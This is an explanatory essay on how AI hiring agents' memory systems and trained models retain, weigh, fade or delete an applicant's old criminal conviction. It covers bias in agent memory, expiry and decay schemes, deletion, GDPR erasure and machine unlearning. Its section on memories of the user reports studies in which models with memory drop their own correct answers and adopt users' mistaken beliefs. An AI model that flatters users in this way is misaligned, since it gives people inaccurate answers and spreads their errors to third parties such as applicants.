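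The second column below shows how much this measure of bias, averaged over nine traits, rose after 80 questions, about 30% of which carried a prejudice. Mem0, LangMem and Letta are memory systems.

| Agent | Rise without labels | Rise with labels from Llama-3.2-3B | Rise with labels from DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with Mem0 | 5.65 | 6.25 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with LangMem | 2.31 | 1.85 | 1.05 |
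| DeepSeek-V3.1 with Letta | 1.72 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 3 with Mem0 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 3 with LangMem | 2.43 | 2.55 | 1.10 |
| Claude Haiku 3 with Letta | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

A separate model with no memory made the labels by inspecting each stored passage. If it suspected bias, it attached a label giving the type of bias, its direction and how to correct for it. Labels from DeepSeek-V3.1 cut the rise by 43% to 55%, while those from Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, gave little consistent reduction. The fixed instruction to stay neutral reduced the rise by 4% for DeepSeek and 15% for Claude when they used LangMem. Ma and colleagues noticed that this instruction often led the agent to overcompensate in favour of marginalised groups, which also increases the differences between groups.

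GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash hardly became more biased, so a long memory doesn't always increase bias. But in about 70% of the combinations, a prejudice about one trait also increased bias on another. For example, agents told that poor people were unreliable often penalised racial minorities more heavily in hiring tasks. The agents were judging third parties who had nothing to do with the user's stories, which makes the study more relevant to hiring than most work on memory.

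The inspecting model was checking for prejudice against groups, and "not suited to handling cash" mentions no group. A useful label for that line would instead give the date of the judgement and the evidence behind it, for example "written two years ago on the basis of one conviction at 18; check again". The timing of the inspection also matters. Ma and colleagues describe it both as a step before storage and as a step after retrieval. An inspection before storage would happen once, when the applicant was 26, while one after retrieval could take account of the two years since.

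### Memories of the user

Other experiments show that a model can give weight to a memory that is irrelevant to the question. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models' emotional understanding with questions about third parties, such as how Kevin most likely feels after an unexpected promotion. The right answer doesn't depend on who is asking, yet adding a profile of the user to the model's memory significantly changed the scores of 11 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 91% to 80% when the profile described a privileged user and to 77% when it described a disadvantaged one. If the same happens in hiring, an agent might read an applicant's cover letter differently depending on which recruiter it works for.

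Memory can also make a model more likely to agree with its user. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, created conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, and later asked the model a question it would get wrong if it adopted that belief. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one in 5.7% of cases when it had the full conversation. It switched in 41% of cases when it used Mem0, which stored short extracts instead. On science questions the rise was much smaller, from 1.1% to 3.5%. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that accuracy on factual questions was also 11 to 13 percentage points lower when models used Mem0 than when they had no memory.

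Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to memory systems keeping the user's claim but often dropping the assistant's correction. If a recruiter once said that people with a robbery conviction always reoffend, and the agent replied with evidence that most don't, its memory might keep only the recruiter's remark. When users in the experiment admitted their mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42% to 7%, so the systems could store a correction if it came from the user. An applicant isn't the user and usually has no chance to make a correction.

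### An agent's own earlier verdict

An agent that has stored an assessment of an applicant may also treat its earlier verdict as a starting point, which psychologists call anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied this in models that grade text. The model saw no history in one condition, a note that the text was a revision in another, and that note plus the number of attempts and an earlier score in a third. The paper concludes that earlier scores make the new evaluation less independent.

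An agent's judgment of an applicant can also be affected by past verdicts on other people. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) separately varied the facts of past cases and their recorded outcomes. It found that strong facts in a past case made the new case look weaker, while a past approval made a new approval more likely. An agent that retrieves the records of five rejected applicants with convictions might therefore lean towards rejecting a sixth because of those outcomes, even if the facts of the earlier cases would have made the sixth look good by comparison.

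### Whether models discount a dated offence

An agent could give an old robbery too much weight even without any prejudice about groups. The obvious test is to show a model the same offence, committed 1, 5 or 15 years ago, and see whether its judgement changes. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this.

Some existing tests cover part of this problem. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise that a stored fact no longer holds, including when a change in one part of a person's life makes other memories out of date. The best model got 55% right. Like Hu and colleagues' test of selective forgetting, it doesn't cover old facts that are still true, such as the robbery conviction.

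*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) came closer to testing forgiveness. It described two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had damaged their own health by drinking, smoking, taking drugs or eating badly, and had either stopped or continued after the diagnosis. Models blamed that patient about as much as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale where people averaged 4.42. But people tended to give the kidney to the other patient, while the models preferred to choose at random. So a model that morally disapproves of the robbery wouldn't necessarily reject the applicant. However, the experiment varied whether the patient had stopped, not how long ago, and a model may treat a hospital's duty to patients differently from an employer's choice among applicants.

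Some direct evidence on criminal history comes from *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), in which GPT-4o-mini judged which defendants were most likely to reoffend. It relied on past arrests and convictions more than on anything else, although prior history did not predict reoffending in that data. This is a small, old model, but its mistake is understandable. Criminal history usually does predict reoffending, and the model applied that general rule to data where it did not hold.

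Newer models can make a similar mistake. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, choose which of two simulated patients needed treatment first. They had generated the data, so they knew exactly how much each field predicted. To measure a model's reliance on certain fields, they changed those fields and recorded how far its choices moved. When the fields predicted nothing, the language models' choices still moved by 21 to 29 percentage points, while an ordinary statistical model given the same 80 examples correctly gave those fields no weight on average. As the fields became more informative, the statistical model's reliance rose from zero to 23 points, but reliance pooled over three of the language models rose only about a twentieth as much.

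If models behave the same way with convictions, an agent will give a 15-year-old robbery almost as much weight as a recent one. It is far from certain that they do, because Wu and Xiao's models had to learn the value of unfamiliar numbers from examples, whereas a model's training data probably includes plenty about people growing out of crime. An agent may therefore discount an old offence properly when it is given the date.

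Games between agents give another reason for concern. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds language models could see in repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In some settings, cooperation was highest when the models saw five rounds or fewer and fell as the history grew, apparently because old defections slowed the recovery of trust. Longer memory had favoured cooperation in the evolutionary models of the same kind of game, so language models may handle a long record of wrongs less well than an ideal player would.

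### An experiment that would settle it

A researcher could take ordinary applications for warehouse and cashier jobs and give the agent a memory of one robbery conviction from 1, 5, 10 or 15 years ago. For comparison, a matching application would have no conviction.

An applicant's age equals their age at the offence plus the years since, so a test can't vary the years while holding both ages fixed. If the robbery always happened at 18, the applicants would be 19, 23, 28 and 33, and the agent might rate the older ones higher for their maturity. If every applicant were 40, the offences would fall at 39, 35, 30 and 25, and the agent might judge a robbery at 39 more harshly than one in someone's youth. Running both versions, each with applicants of the same ages who have no record, would help separate these effects.

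The researcher would also need a standard for the right amount of discounting. In line with the reset principle, it should be the risk on the day of the check. The invented two-type example used earlier for people convicted at 18 gives the following yearly risks of a new offence:

| Years since the robbery | With the conviction | Without one, at the same age | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1% | 4.2% | 9.9 points |
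| 5 | 7.5% | 2.7% | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 3.6% | 2.2% | 1.4 points |
| 15 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 0.4 points |

A real test would take these figures from reoffending data. The agent should first estimate the risk and then, in separate runs, decide whom to shortlist. The test needs both because an agent might estimate the risk at 3.6% and still reject everyone with a record. Its shortlisting decisions also needn't change in step with the last column. If the limit is a 5% risk, the agent should reject the applicant at five years and accept the same person at ten, so a sudden change between those points would be correct.

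Several versions of the memory would show whether the stored wording causes the trouble:

- the conviction with its date
- the conviction without a date
- the line about cash alone
- the dated conviction together with the line about cash

Half the runs should include a new check showing no later offence, so that the agent doesn't have to guess whether there was one. If the penalty for the dated conviction shrinks over the years and the penalty for the line about cash doesn't, employers should keep the facts and discard the old judgements. If neither shrinks, dates alone won't help, and the employer would do better to calculate the risk with a separate model or withhold old convictions from the agent.

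The test would be practical to run. A researcher needs about 1,600 applications for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in a shortlisting rate near 50%. The applications should come from many different CVs, since repeated runs of the same CV add little information. Nghiem and colleagues ran 100,000 trials, enough for more than 60 groups of that size.

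### What the companies' own rules cover

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company's model Claude should behave, includes privacy and fairness among the values Claude should weigh. It also tells Claude not to help a business discriminate illegally against users or violate their privacy. In hiring, though, the user is normally the recruiter. Claude should still consider the applicant's interests, but the specific protection for users doesn't mention the people they judge.

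OpenAI's Model Spec asks for consistent treatment of similar cases, no discrimination by protected traits, and care with private information about people. But a criminal record generally isn't a protected trait under US federal law, and a conviction is often public. The consistency principle also doesn't settle whether a robbery from last month and one from ten years ago are similar. Neither company's document has a rule on how much a true fact about a third party should count as it ages.

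Some legal scholars want such rules. Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann (2026), in *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, and the Future of Criminal Justice*, argue that institutions can keep a conviction on file while giving it less weight in judging the person. They propose four rights for people with a record:

- limits on the weight of older records
- re-evaluation in light of how the person has changed
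- reassessment of inferences that affect the person's life
- time limits on using records for particular decisions

The right to have inferences reassessed would cover the line about cash, which a time limit on convictions alone could miss. Fenwick and colleagues accept that some conduct may stay relevant for a long time if a later decision involves a closely related risk. An employer hiring a cashier could argue that a robbery is closely related to the risk of theft, but would then have to show that it still predicts theft after ten years.

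## Making an agent's stored memories fade or expire

Developers already build agents whose memories fade or expire, mostly to save storage and to keep old material from crowding out useful results. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, distinguishes passive forgetting, in which memories lose strength over time, from active forgetting, in which the system deliberately removes or invalidates particular memories. Either kind could remove the applicant's robbery conviction from an employer's agent or keep it indefinitely, depending on when the system starts counting a memory's age and what makes it start over.

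### A fixed expiry date

The simplest method attaches an expiry date to each record when the agent writes it. Searches skip expired records, and a scheduled job deletes them. No language model has to judge whether a record still matters, so an auditor can check compliance with a database query.

When a record expires depends on the date the software counts from. Suppose an applicant was convicted at 18, the agent stored the conviction when the applicant was 26, and records expire after seven years. If the limit runs from the conviction, the record expired when the applicant was 25, and the agent should never have stored it. If the limit runs from the day of storage, the record lasts until the applicant is 33. If the agent rewrites its notes when the applicant is 28 and the software treats the rewritten note as new, the record lasts until the applicant is 35.

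A developer can prevent this by counting the time to expiry from the event itself and giving each summary the earliest expiry date among its sources. When that date arrives, the agent can write a new summary from the sources that remain. The developer also has to apply the date everywhere the software reads memory. If only the search step checks it, a background process that merges notes may copy an expired record of a conviction into a new note.

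### Adding up recency, importance and relevance

A decaying score changes a memory's place in the search results instead of removing it on a set day. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, used such a score for 25 simulated characters in a small virtual town. Each character kept a log of everything it observed, which was too long for the language model to read at once. The software therefore scored every memory and gave the model the highest-scoring ones that fitted:

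score = recency + importance + relevance.

Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the memory, so it halves in just under six days and falls to about 3% of its original value after a month. The language model rates each memory's importance once, when the agent creates it, from 1 for something mundane like brushing teeth to 10 for something poignant like a break-up. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The software rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The formula allows a different weight for each score, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

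These characters planned a Valentine's Day party and never screened anyone for a job. But *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use the same scheme. Here is how it could rank two records about the applicant, with invented values:

| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery conviction, not retrieved for two years | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
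| New reference from a recent employer | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

Even with the largest recency advantage the formula allows, the reference ranks below the record of the robbery, so a model with room for only one record reads about the robbery.

Retrieving the conviction also makes it recent again. Its recency rises from 0 to 1 and its score from 1.8 to 2.8, so its lead over the reference grows from 0.1 to 1.1. Before this retrieval, a developer could have put the reference ahead by weighting recency above 1.1. Afterwards, no recency weight can do so, because both records are equally recent.

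If recency were counted from the date of the offence, retrieving the memory would no longer reset its score, but the score would still decay far too fast for judging applicants. With a decay factor of 0.995 per hour, a conviction from last year and one from ten years ago both have a recency of practically zero, although the newer one is a much better guide to the applicant's present risk.

The score also determines only whether the model sees a memory, not how much the memory then counts, so letting the score decay doesn't discount old memories. If the agent has six records about the applicant and room for ten, the model reads all six and the decay makes no difference.

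Park and colleagues' agents also write "reflections". When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the agent draws general conclusions from its latest memories and stores them as new memories. A hiring agent built this way could turn a background report of a robbery into "not suited to handling cash", and that conclusion would start with a full recency score however old the robbery was. But each reflection includes pointers to the memories behind it, so an auditor could use software to find the conclusions that depend on a particular record.

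### Start and end dates on facts

Zep, a commercial memory service, attaches dates to facts instead of letting them fade. In *Zep*, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe how their company's system stores facts as links in a graph, such as one between a person and an employer. Each link can carry four dates: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it and when the system marked it as out of date.

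If the agent learns in 2024 that the applicant works in a warehouse, it records the job with a start date. When it learns in 2026 that the applicant has moved to a supermarket, a language model checks the new fact against similar old ones for contradictions. Zep then records the warehouse job as ending on the day the supermarket job began, but keeps it in the graph. A graph-based version of Mem0 likewise marks outdated relationships as invalid without deleting them, according to *GASim* (2026).

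Keeping both sets of dates lets an auditor reconstruct what was true on a given day and what the agent had on file that day. This would help an applicant who disputes a rejection from two years ago.

Zep does nothing to make the robbery expire. Its published instructions tell the model to give a one-off event only a start date. No later fact contradicts the conviction, so it never gets an end date. The model that makes the decision receives each fact with a date range, and it might treat a missing end date as a sign that the problem continues.

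Another instruction could make the conviction look newer than it is. When a fact is stated in the present tense, the model must use the message's date as the fact's start date. A 2024 report that says "the applicant has a robbery conviction" without giving the year could therefore produce a fact that starts in 2024 instead of 2016. The developer needs to supply the conviction date separately rather than leave the model to infer it from the verb tense.

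Rasmussen and colleagues tested Zep on questions about chat histories that averaged about 115,000 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4o answered 71% correctly with Zep and 60% when given the whole history. With Zep it took 2.6 seconds instead of 29, because it received only about 1,600 tokens. Its accuracy on questions about time rose from 45% to 62%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini improved overall but did slightly worse on questions about facts that had changed. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that weaker models may need help understanding the dates.

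Storing dates also doesn't guarantee that the search uses them. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves memories. One of Zep's optional ranking methods favours facts that come up often in conversation, so a conviction would become easier to find if several recruiters mentioned it.

### Memories that fade unless the agent uses them

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, imitate human forgetting more closely. Each memory has a strength v between 0 and 1, which after t days is

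v(t) = v(0) · exp(−λt^β), with λ = 0.1 · exp(−μI).

I is the memory's importance, which is higher for memories that are new, relevant to recent conversations or often used by the agent. The constant μ sets how much importance slows the decay. Memories with an importance of at least 0.7 enter a long-term layer, where β is 0.8, and those that fall below 0.3 move to a short-term layer, where β is 1.2. A memory with an importance of 0 loses half its strength in about 11 days in the long-term layer and about 5 days in the short-term layer.

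A memory regains part of its lost strength each time the agent uses it, though repeated uses within a short period add less and less. The software deletes memories that become too weak or go unused for too long.

In a 30-day simulation, FadeMem retained 82% of critical facts, such as a user's preferences, while using 55% of the storage. Mem0 retained 78% and used 100% of the storage. On a separate test of questions that require combining several facts, FadeMem scored 29.4 out of 100 and Mem0 scored 28.4. These are good results for a method that discards so much, but a month-long simulation provides little evidence about how to treat a ten-year-old conviction.

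After three months without use, a memory of no importance in the long-term layer would have under 3% of its original strength. If the applicant came back after two years, the agent would probably have forgotten the robbery and any good reference. An applicant who applied every week would be worse off, because the agent would use its memory of the conviction each time, which would strengthen it.

FadeMem also merges similar memories, and the merged memory fades more slowly. If the agent took three notes from one background report and merged them, the formula would divide λ by 1 + log 3, which is about 2.1 with natural logarithms. The half-life would rise from 11 days to about 28, even though all three notes describe the same robbery.

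The method is also poorly suited to correcting errors. When a new memory contradicts an old one, FadeMem weakens the old one by an amount that grows with the difference in their ages. Suppose a background report attributes someone else's robbery to the applicant, who corrects it the next day. The two records are almost the same age, so the false one loses very little strength. In tests with 4,075 planted conflicts, FadeMem chose the right way to handle a contradiction only 66% of the time, compared with 62% for Mem0.

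### Why efficient forgetting isn't fair forgetting

Later work mostly has the same aim. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) removes "obsolete or low-utility memories" from a graph while preserving the connections between the rest. *Deep Research* describes Memory-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to train a separate agent to decide when to delete memories. *FSFM* (2026), however, also makes an ethical case. It argues that selective forgetting can make agents more efficient and secure and can bring them closer to human values, though whether it does the latter depends on what the agent forgets and why.

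| Method | What starts the clock | What can reset or slow it | What happens to the robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | A date the designer chooses | Rewriting the record, if the software dates it afresh | It disappears on a set day |
| *Generative Agents* | The last retrieval | Every retrieval | It ranks highly as long as recruiters keep asking about crime |
| Zep | Nothing, since only a contradiction ends a fact | Not applicable | It stays on file without an end date |
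| FadeMem | The creation of the memory | Use and merging | It lasts if the agent keeps using it |
| Hazard-based discounting | The start of the person's time clean | A new offence | It counts for less with each clean year |

Only the last clock depends on what the applicant has done. In *Generative Agents* and FadeMem, two people with the same conviction and the same ten clean years could get different treatment because recruiters had searched for one of them more often, even though recruiters' interest in an applicant isn't evidence of the applicant's risk.

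Decay built for efficiency is therefore not a fairness rule, because it removes what the agent doesn't use, while the applicant objects to a record that employers want to use. It may accidentally help some applicants whose files nobody has looked at for months, but it will erase their references just as readily.

### What happens when an agent keeps everything

Efficiency and fairness do both give an agent reason not to store every past judgement. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on answering questions about health records, planning a car's path and identifying network attacks. Each agent started with a small set of examples and could add its own completed work. Before each new task, it retrieved the most similar past cases as examples to follow.

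| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 41% | 60% |
| All its work | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| Work that a language model judged to be good | 31% | 37% | 61% |
| Work that matched the known right answer | 39% | 51% | 63% |

The figures are success rates. Adding everything was worse than adding nothing on two of the tasks and no better on the third. Xiong and colleagues traced this to "experience-following", the agent's tendency to produce a similar output when a new task closely resembles a stored one. If the stored answer was wrong, the agent may repeat the mistake and store it again, so it has two bad examples to follow on later tasks.

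They then let the agents delete memories that had been used several times with poor results. When the agents could check results against the right answers, success rose from 39% to 43% on health records, from 51% to 52% on driving and from 63% to 68% on network attacks. When a language model judged the results instead, success rose by less than a point on health records but fell from 37% to 34% on driving and from 61% to 53% on network attacks, partly because the judge sometimes removed useful examples. A simpler rule that deleted rarely retrieved memories greatly reduced storage and usually lowered success by less than two points.

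None of these tasks involved judging people, but hiring has the conditions under which errors spread. The applicant's form at 28 will closely resemble the one from two years before, so a search will find the old rejection, and the agent may follow it. The employer also lacks the right answers that made deletion work so well. Seeing how its hires turn out can show the agent that it was too lenient, but the employer never learns whether someone it rejected would have been a good employee, so the agent will hardly ever discover that it was too harsh.

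### Copies that survive deletion

Deleting the record of the robbery may leave its content in a summary. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this with invented secrets, each a random code that a user mentioned in passing during a long chat history. The agent stored the original messages and, in some versions, a summary of key facts or a one-sentence summary. The researchers deleted the secret in different ways, then tried to recover it by asking for it directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and posing as a developer who needed a copy of the memory.

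The results below are for key-fact summaries. They give the share of secrets that the researchers could still recover from whichever store leaked more:

| Deletion method | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 20% |
| Delete the secret from the original messages only | 21% | 22% |
| Delete it there and rewrite the summaries from the cleaned messages | 0% | 0% |
| Delete it from both originals and summaries | 0% | 0% |
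| Replace it in both with a marker showing a redaction | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the original did nothing about the copy in the summary. Any method that also dealt with the summary removed the secret completely.

The zeros are encouraging, but the deletion test was easy. It used only 50 chat histories and counted a secret as recovered only if the agent reproduced the code exactly. A record of a deleted conviction can remain in memory in other words. A search for "robbery" won't find "not suited to handling cash", even if the agent wrote that only because of the robbery. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their matching can't detect paraphrases, and they didn't look for traces in caches or in the numerical representations that search software uses.

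The share of convictions that survives in summaries could also be well above 20%. A summary of key facts often drops a random code. In the main experiment with Gemma, summarising cut the recovery of codes from 73% to 29%, but the agent remembered ordinary facts about the user almost as well as before. A robbery in a job applicant's file is the kind of key fact a summary would keep.

Rewriting a summary also requires the original text. If the employer has already thrown away the background report, the agent cannot write a version that omits the conviction, and the employer has to delete the whole summary. Merged memories make this harder, because one sentence may combine the conviction with a good attendance record.

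A redaction marker has a different problem in hiring. An agent that finds the words "criminal history" followed by a redaction can guess that there was something to hide, much as readers could when Equifax added notices to some credit reports. Deleting the whole line is therefore safer. Chen and colleagues tested whether the model could still produce the secret, but they didn't test whether it would judge someone more harshly because of the redaction.

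### How well organisations delete data in Europe

In 2025, 32 of the privacy regulators that enforce the GDPR asked organisations how they handled requests for erasure. The results appear in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings these regulators together. Almost two thirds of the 32 regulators rated compliance as average. But only 764 of nearly 8,000 organisations responded, and the board suggests that some of the others may have had no procedure for handling requests or feared an investigation. Compliance among all the organisations may therefore be worse than among those that responded.

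Half the authorities had concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for erasing someone's data from backups and waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. If an employer that did this restored its system after a cyberattack, its agent could regain the record of a conviction that the employer had erased the week before. To prevent this, the employer would need to keep a list of past erasures and repeat them after every restoration.

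Some organisations also anonymised data instead of deleting it but did it badly, for example by masking only part of a record. Removing the applicant's name from a note would do little to hide their identity if the note still gave their age, town, employer and offence. Others struggled to decide how long to keep data. One organisation applied the longest retention period for any of its activities to all of them.

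Job applicants rarely ask for erasure, which is the most important finding for hiring. Most of the organisations had received no requests in the previous two years, and applicants and employees were less likely than customers to make one. Some may not know about the right, and an applicant can hardly ask an employer to erase a line about cash without knowing the line exists. An agent that deletes only on request will therefore keep nearly everything, so expiry has to be automatic.

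### Logs that an employer must keep

An employer may also be legally required to keep records, as under the American rules on retaining job applications. To explain an AI agent's decision, an employer would need a log of what the model read, and that log would contain the conviction.

One of the GDPR's exceptions to erasure covers data that another European or national law requires an organisation to keep. But the regulators found that some organisations applied the exceptions without examining each case. When an organisation has grounds to refuse erasure, the EDPB points to safeguards such as restricting its use of the data or keeping the data in a separate system.

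These safeguards resolve most of the conflict, because the employer can remove the conviction from the agent's memory and leave it in a log that the agent can't search. A security risk remains, since a hacker or a curious manager might open the log. The person being judged may also have conflicting interests. Someone whose file contained another person's robbery wants the error gone, but may need the log to prove that they lost a job because of it.

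Even a record of the deletion can reveal what was deleted. The board lists automatic proof of deletion among the good practices it found. But if that proof reads "robbery conviction erased on 3 March", the employer still has a record of the conviction. The proof should contain only a reference number and a date.

### A design for the applicant

An employer could combine these methods by setting a different expiry date for each purpose. Some organisations in the European study already used a "data deletion matrix", which lists each type of data with its legal basis and retention period. For the applicant, it might look like this:

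| Record | Use in a later hiring decision | Sealed audit copy |
|---|---|---|
| The conviction, with its date, the release date and the source | None, once the employer has decided on the current application | Until the legal retention period ends |
| The agent's assessment, such as the line about cash | None | Until the legal retention period ends |
| A good reference | Two years, if the applicant agrees | Until the legal retention period ends |
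| A general policy on old convictions, naming nobody | Until the employer changes it | Not needed |

When the applicant first applies at 26, the agent stores the conviction as a dated fact and uses it only for that decision, if the law allows. Once the employer has decided, ordinary software with fixed rules moves the report, the log and the line about cash into the audit copy, so the agent can't decide to keep something because it looks useful. The audit copy has its own password and a fixed deletion date, and the agent has no tool for opening it. A person can open it to investigate a complaint, and the system records who did so.

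When the applicant returns at 28, the agent no longer has its old judgement of them. If the employer still needs a criminal record check, it buys a new one. If the new report lawfully includes the robbery, a separate statistical model estimates the applicant's current risk from the dates and the years with a clean record since. The language model receives only whether that risk is below the employer's limit, so it can't rank the applicant behind someone whose risk is a point lower. If the report omits the robbery because a state has sealed it or a time limit has passed, the agent has no old copy it could use to get around the law.

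The design makes some decisions less accurate, because the old report might have included a conviction that the new one omits by mistake. But the agent usually couldn't tell whether an omission was a mistake or required by law. An employer that needs greater certainty, such as a care home, should pay for a better check instead of relying on its agent's old notes.

Keeping references for longer than convictions could also disadvantage applicants who have never had a good job. They will have no reference on file, and the agent may count that against them. The employer could tell the agent to ignore missing references, but would have to test whether it did.

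The design covers only what the employer stores, and facts that the model learned in training need other methods. To test the design, a developer can give the agent an invented applicant with a robbery conviction, let it summarise and merge its notes for a few weeks, and then run the expiry process. The developer should compare the agent's decisions about that applicant with those of an identical agent that was never told about the conviction. If the first agent rejects the applicant clearly more often over many runs, some trace of the robbery has survived, even if no remaining note mentions a crime.

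## Removing a person's past from a trained model

After an employer empties its agent's memory, the model the agent runs on may still contain information about the robbery from its training data, such as a local newspaper article about the trial. Nobody can look up the robbery in the model and delete it, because the model doesn't store it as a separate record.

In training, software gives the model a piece of text, measures how well it predicted each next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The article about the trial changes a great many weights by tiny amounts. Other texts change the same weights, so the weights that help the model complete a sentence about this robbery also help it write about other trials and the town where the robbery happened.

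The model may not have retained the robbery. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) explains that models fail to memorise some of their training data and can state things that were never in it, so a developer has to examine the model itself. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, built a test for this. It compares the probability a model gives to the true ending of a sentence, such as "was convicted of robbery", with the probability it gives to false ones, and adjusts for endings that are common for anybody. Staufer tested 15 models on facts about 200 people and found that larger models retained more, and that models retained more about people with a larger presence on the web. The applicant, who appeared in one local newspaper article, is therefore at less risk than a celebrity.

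### What counts as unlearning

The obvious way to remove the article is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers judge quicker methods by how closely they match that result. The full training data is D, the part to forget is F and the rest is R. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the texts, so two models trained on R will differ slightly. A definition of forgetting therefore has to compare the whole range of models that retraining and the quicker method could each produce, as Yoon, Jun and No (2026) do in *Position*.

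Under exact unlearning, the two ranges are identical:

Unlearn(Train(D), F) has the same distribution as Train(R).

Under approximate unlearning, they may differ by up to a chosen tolerance τ:

distance between Unlearn(Train(D), F) and Train(R) ≤ τ.

One common measure of distance is the largest factor by which the probability of any outcome changes. If that factor can be at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, an outcome with a 20% chance after retraction must have a chance between about 18% and 22% after unlearning.

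Neither definition requires the model to stop describing the robbery. If a second newspaper's report stayed in R, a model retrained on R might still describe the crime, even though the developer had unlearned the first article perfectly.

Retraining a large model to remove one person's data costs as much as building it again. Grasshoff and colleagues report that lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR's right to erasure requires this. Some scholars argue that it does, because only full retraining is proven to remove the data. The French regulator, CNIL, accepts that a developer may in principle refuse to retrain because of the cost.

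### Cheaper methods and what they guarantee

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA, a method that reduces the amount of retraining. The developer splits the data into separate parts, called shards, trains a model on each and combines the models' answers. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. To remove the article, the developer retrains that shard's model without it, starting from the copy saved just before the article's slice. This is exact unlearning, because neither that copy nor any of the other models was trained on the article.

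A drawback of SISA is that each model learns from less data. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that SISA keeps its accuracy on simple tasks but has to be combined with other methods on complex ones. Developers also have to choose SISA before training begins. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that SISA takes a lot of computation when requests affect many shards at once. With 20 shards, one request affects a single shard, or 5% of the data. Twenty random requests affect 64% of the shards on average, and 100 affect 99%.

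Gradient methods start from the finished model and adjust its weights. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the text to be forgotten. If the model gives "robbery" a probability of 0.9 after the applicant's name, the loss is about 0.1, and at a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6. Because the loss has no upper limit, gradient ascent can keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the word, which damages whatever else depends on those weights.

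Most later methods therefore minimise a combination of two terms:

λ_f · L_f + λ_r · L_r.

L_f falls as the model forgets the target, L_r rises if the model gets worse on data it should keep, and the two λs set the balance between them. A method called NPO also pushes less hard to forget a text as the model becomes less likely to produce it. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving more weight to the retained data in NPO improved both forgetting and general performance at first, but made forgetting worse beyond a certain point.

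Another approach trains the model to withhold the fact. *LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model, a "teacher" instructed not to reveal the fact and a "student" without that instruction, and trains the student to choose its words as the teacher would. On other subjects the teacher has no such instruction, so the student learns to keep its usual answers. At first, many teachers withheld the fact only for the first few words, and continued the student's answer once it had begun to reveal the fact. Pang and colleagues had to train those teachers to keep withholding it before they were useful.

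An output filter leaves the model unchanged and blocks certain answers before the user sees them. A developer can install one in a day and correct it just as quickly. But the filter has to recognise what it hides, so to block sealed convictions it would need a list of names and offences, the information that sealing laws are meant to keep out of circulation. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can also run it without the filter.

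| Method | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | The removed text had no effect on the new model | The full price of training |
| SISA | The same | Lower accuracy on complex tasks, and heavy retraining when many requests arrive |
| Gradient methods | Usually none, only test results | Damage to other knowledge |
| Training the model to withhold | None about what remains in the weights | Refusals that may fail under unusual questions |
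| Output filter | None, because the weights stay the same | A list of what to hide, and wrongly blocked answers |

### TOFU and its fictitious authors

Researchers comparing these methods could rarely afford to retrain a large model to see what successful forgetting would look like. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) got around this with *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A researcher first trains an existing model on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. To see what successful forgetting would look like, the researcher can give the original model the same extra training without the authors to be forgotten, which takes little compute.

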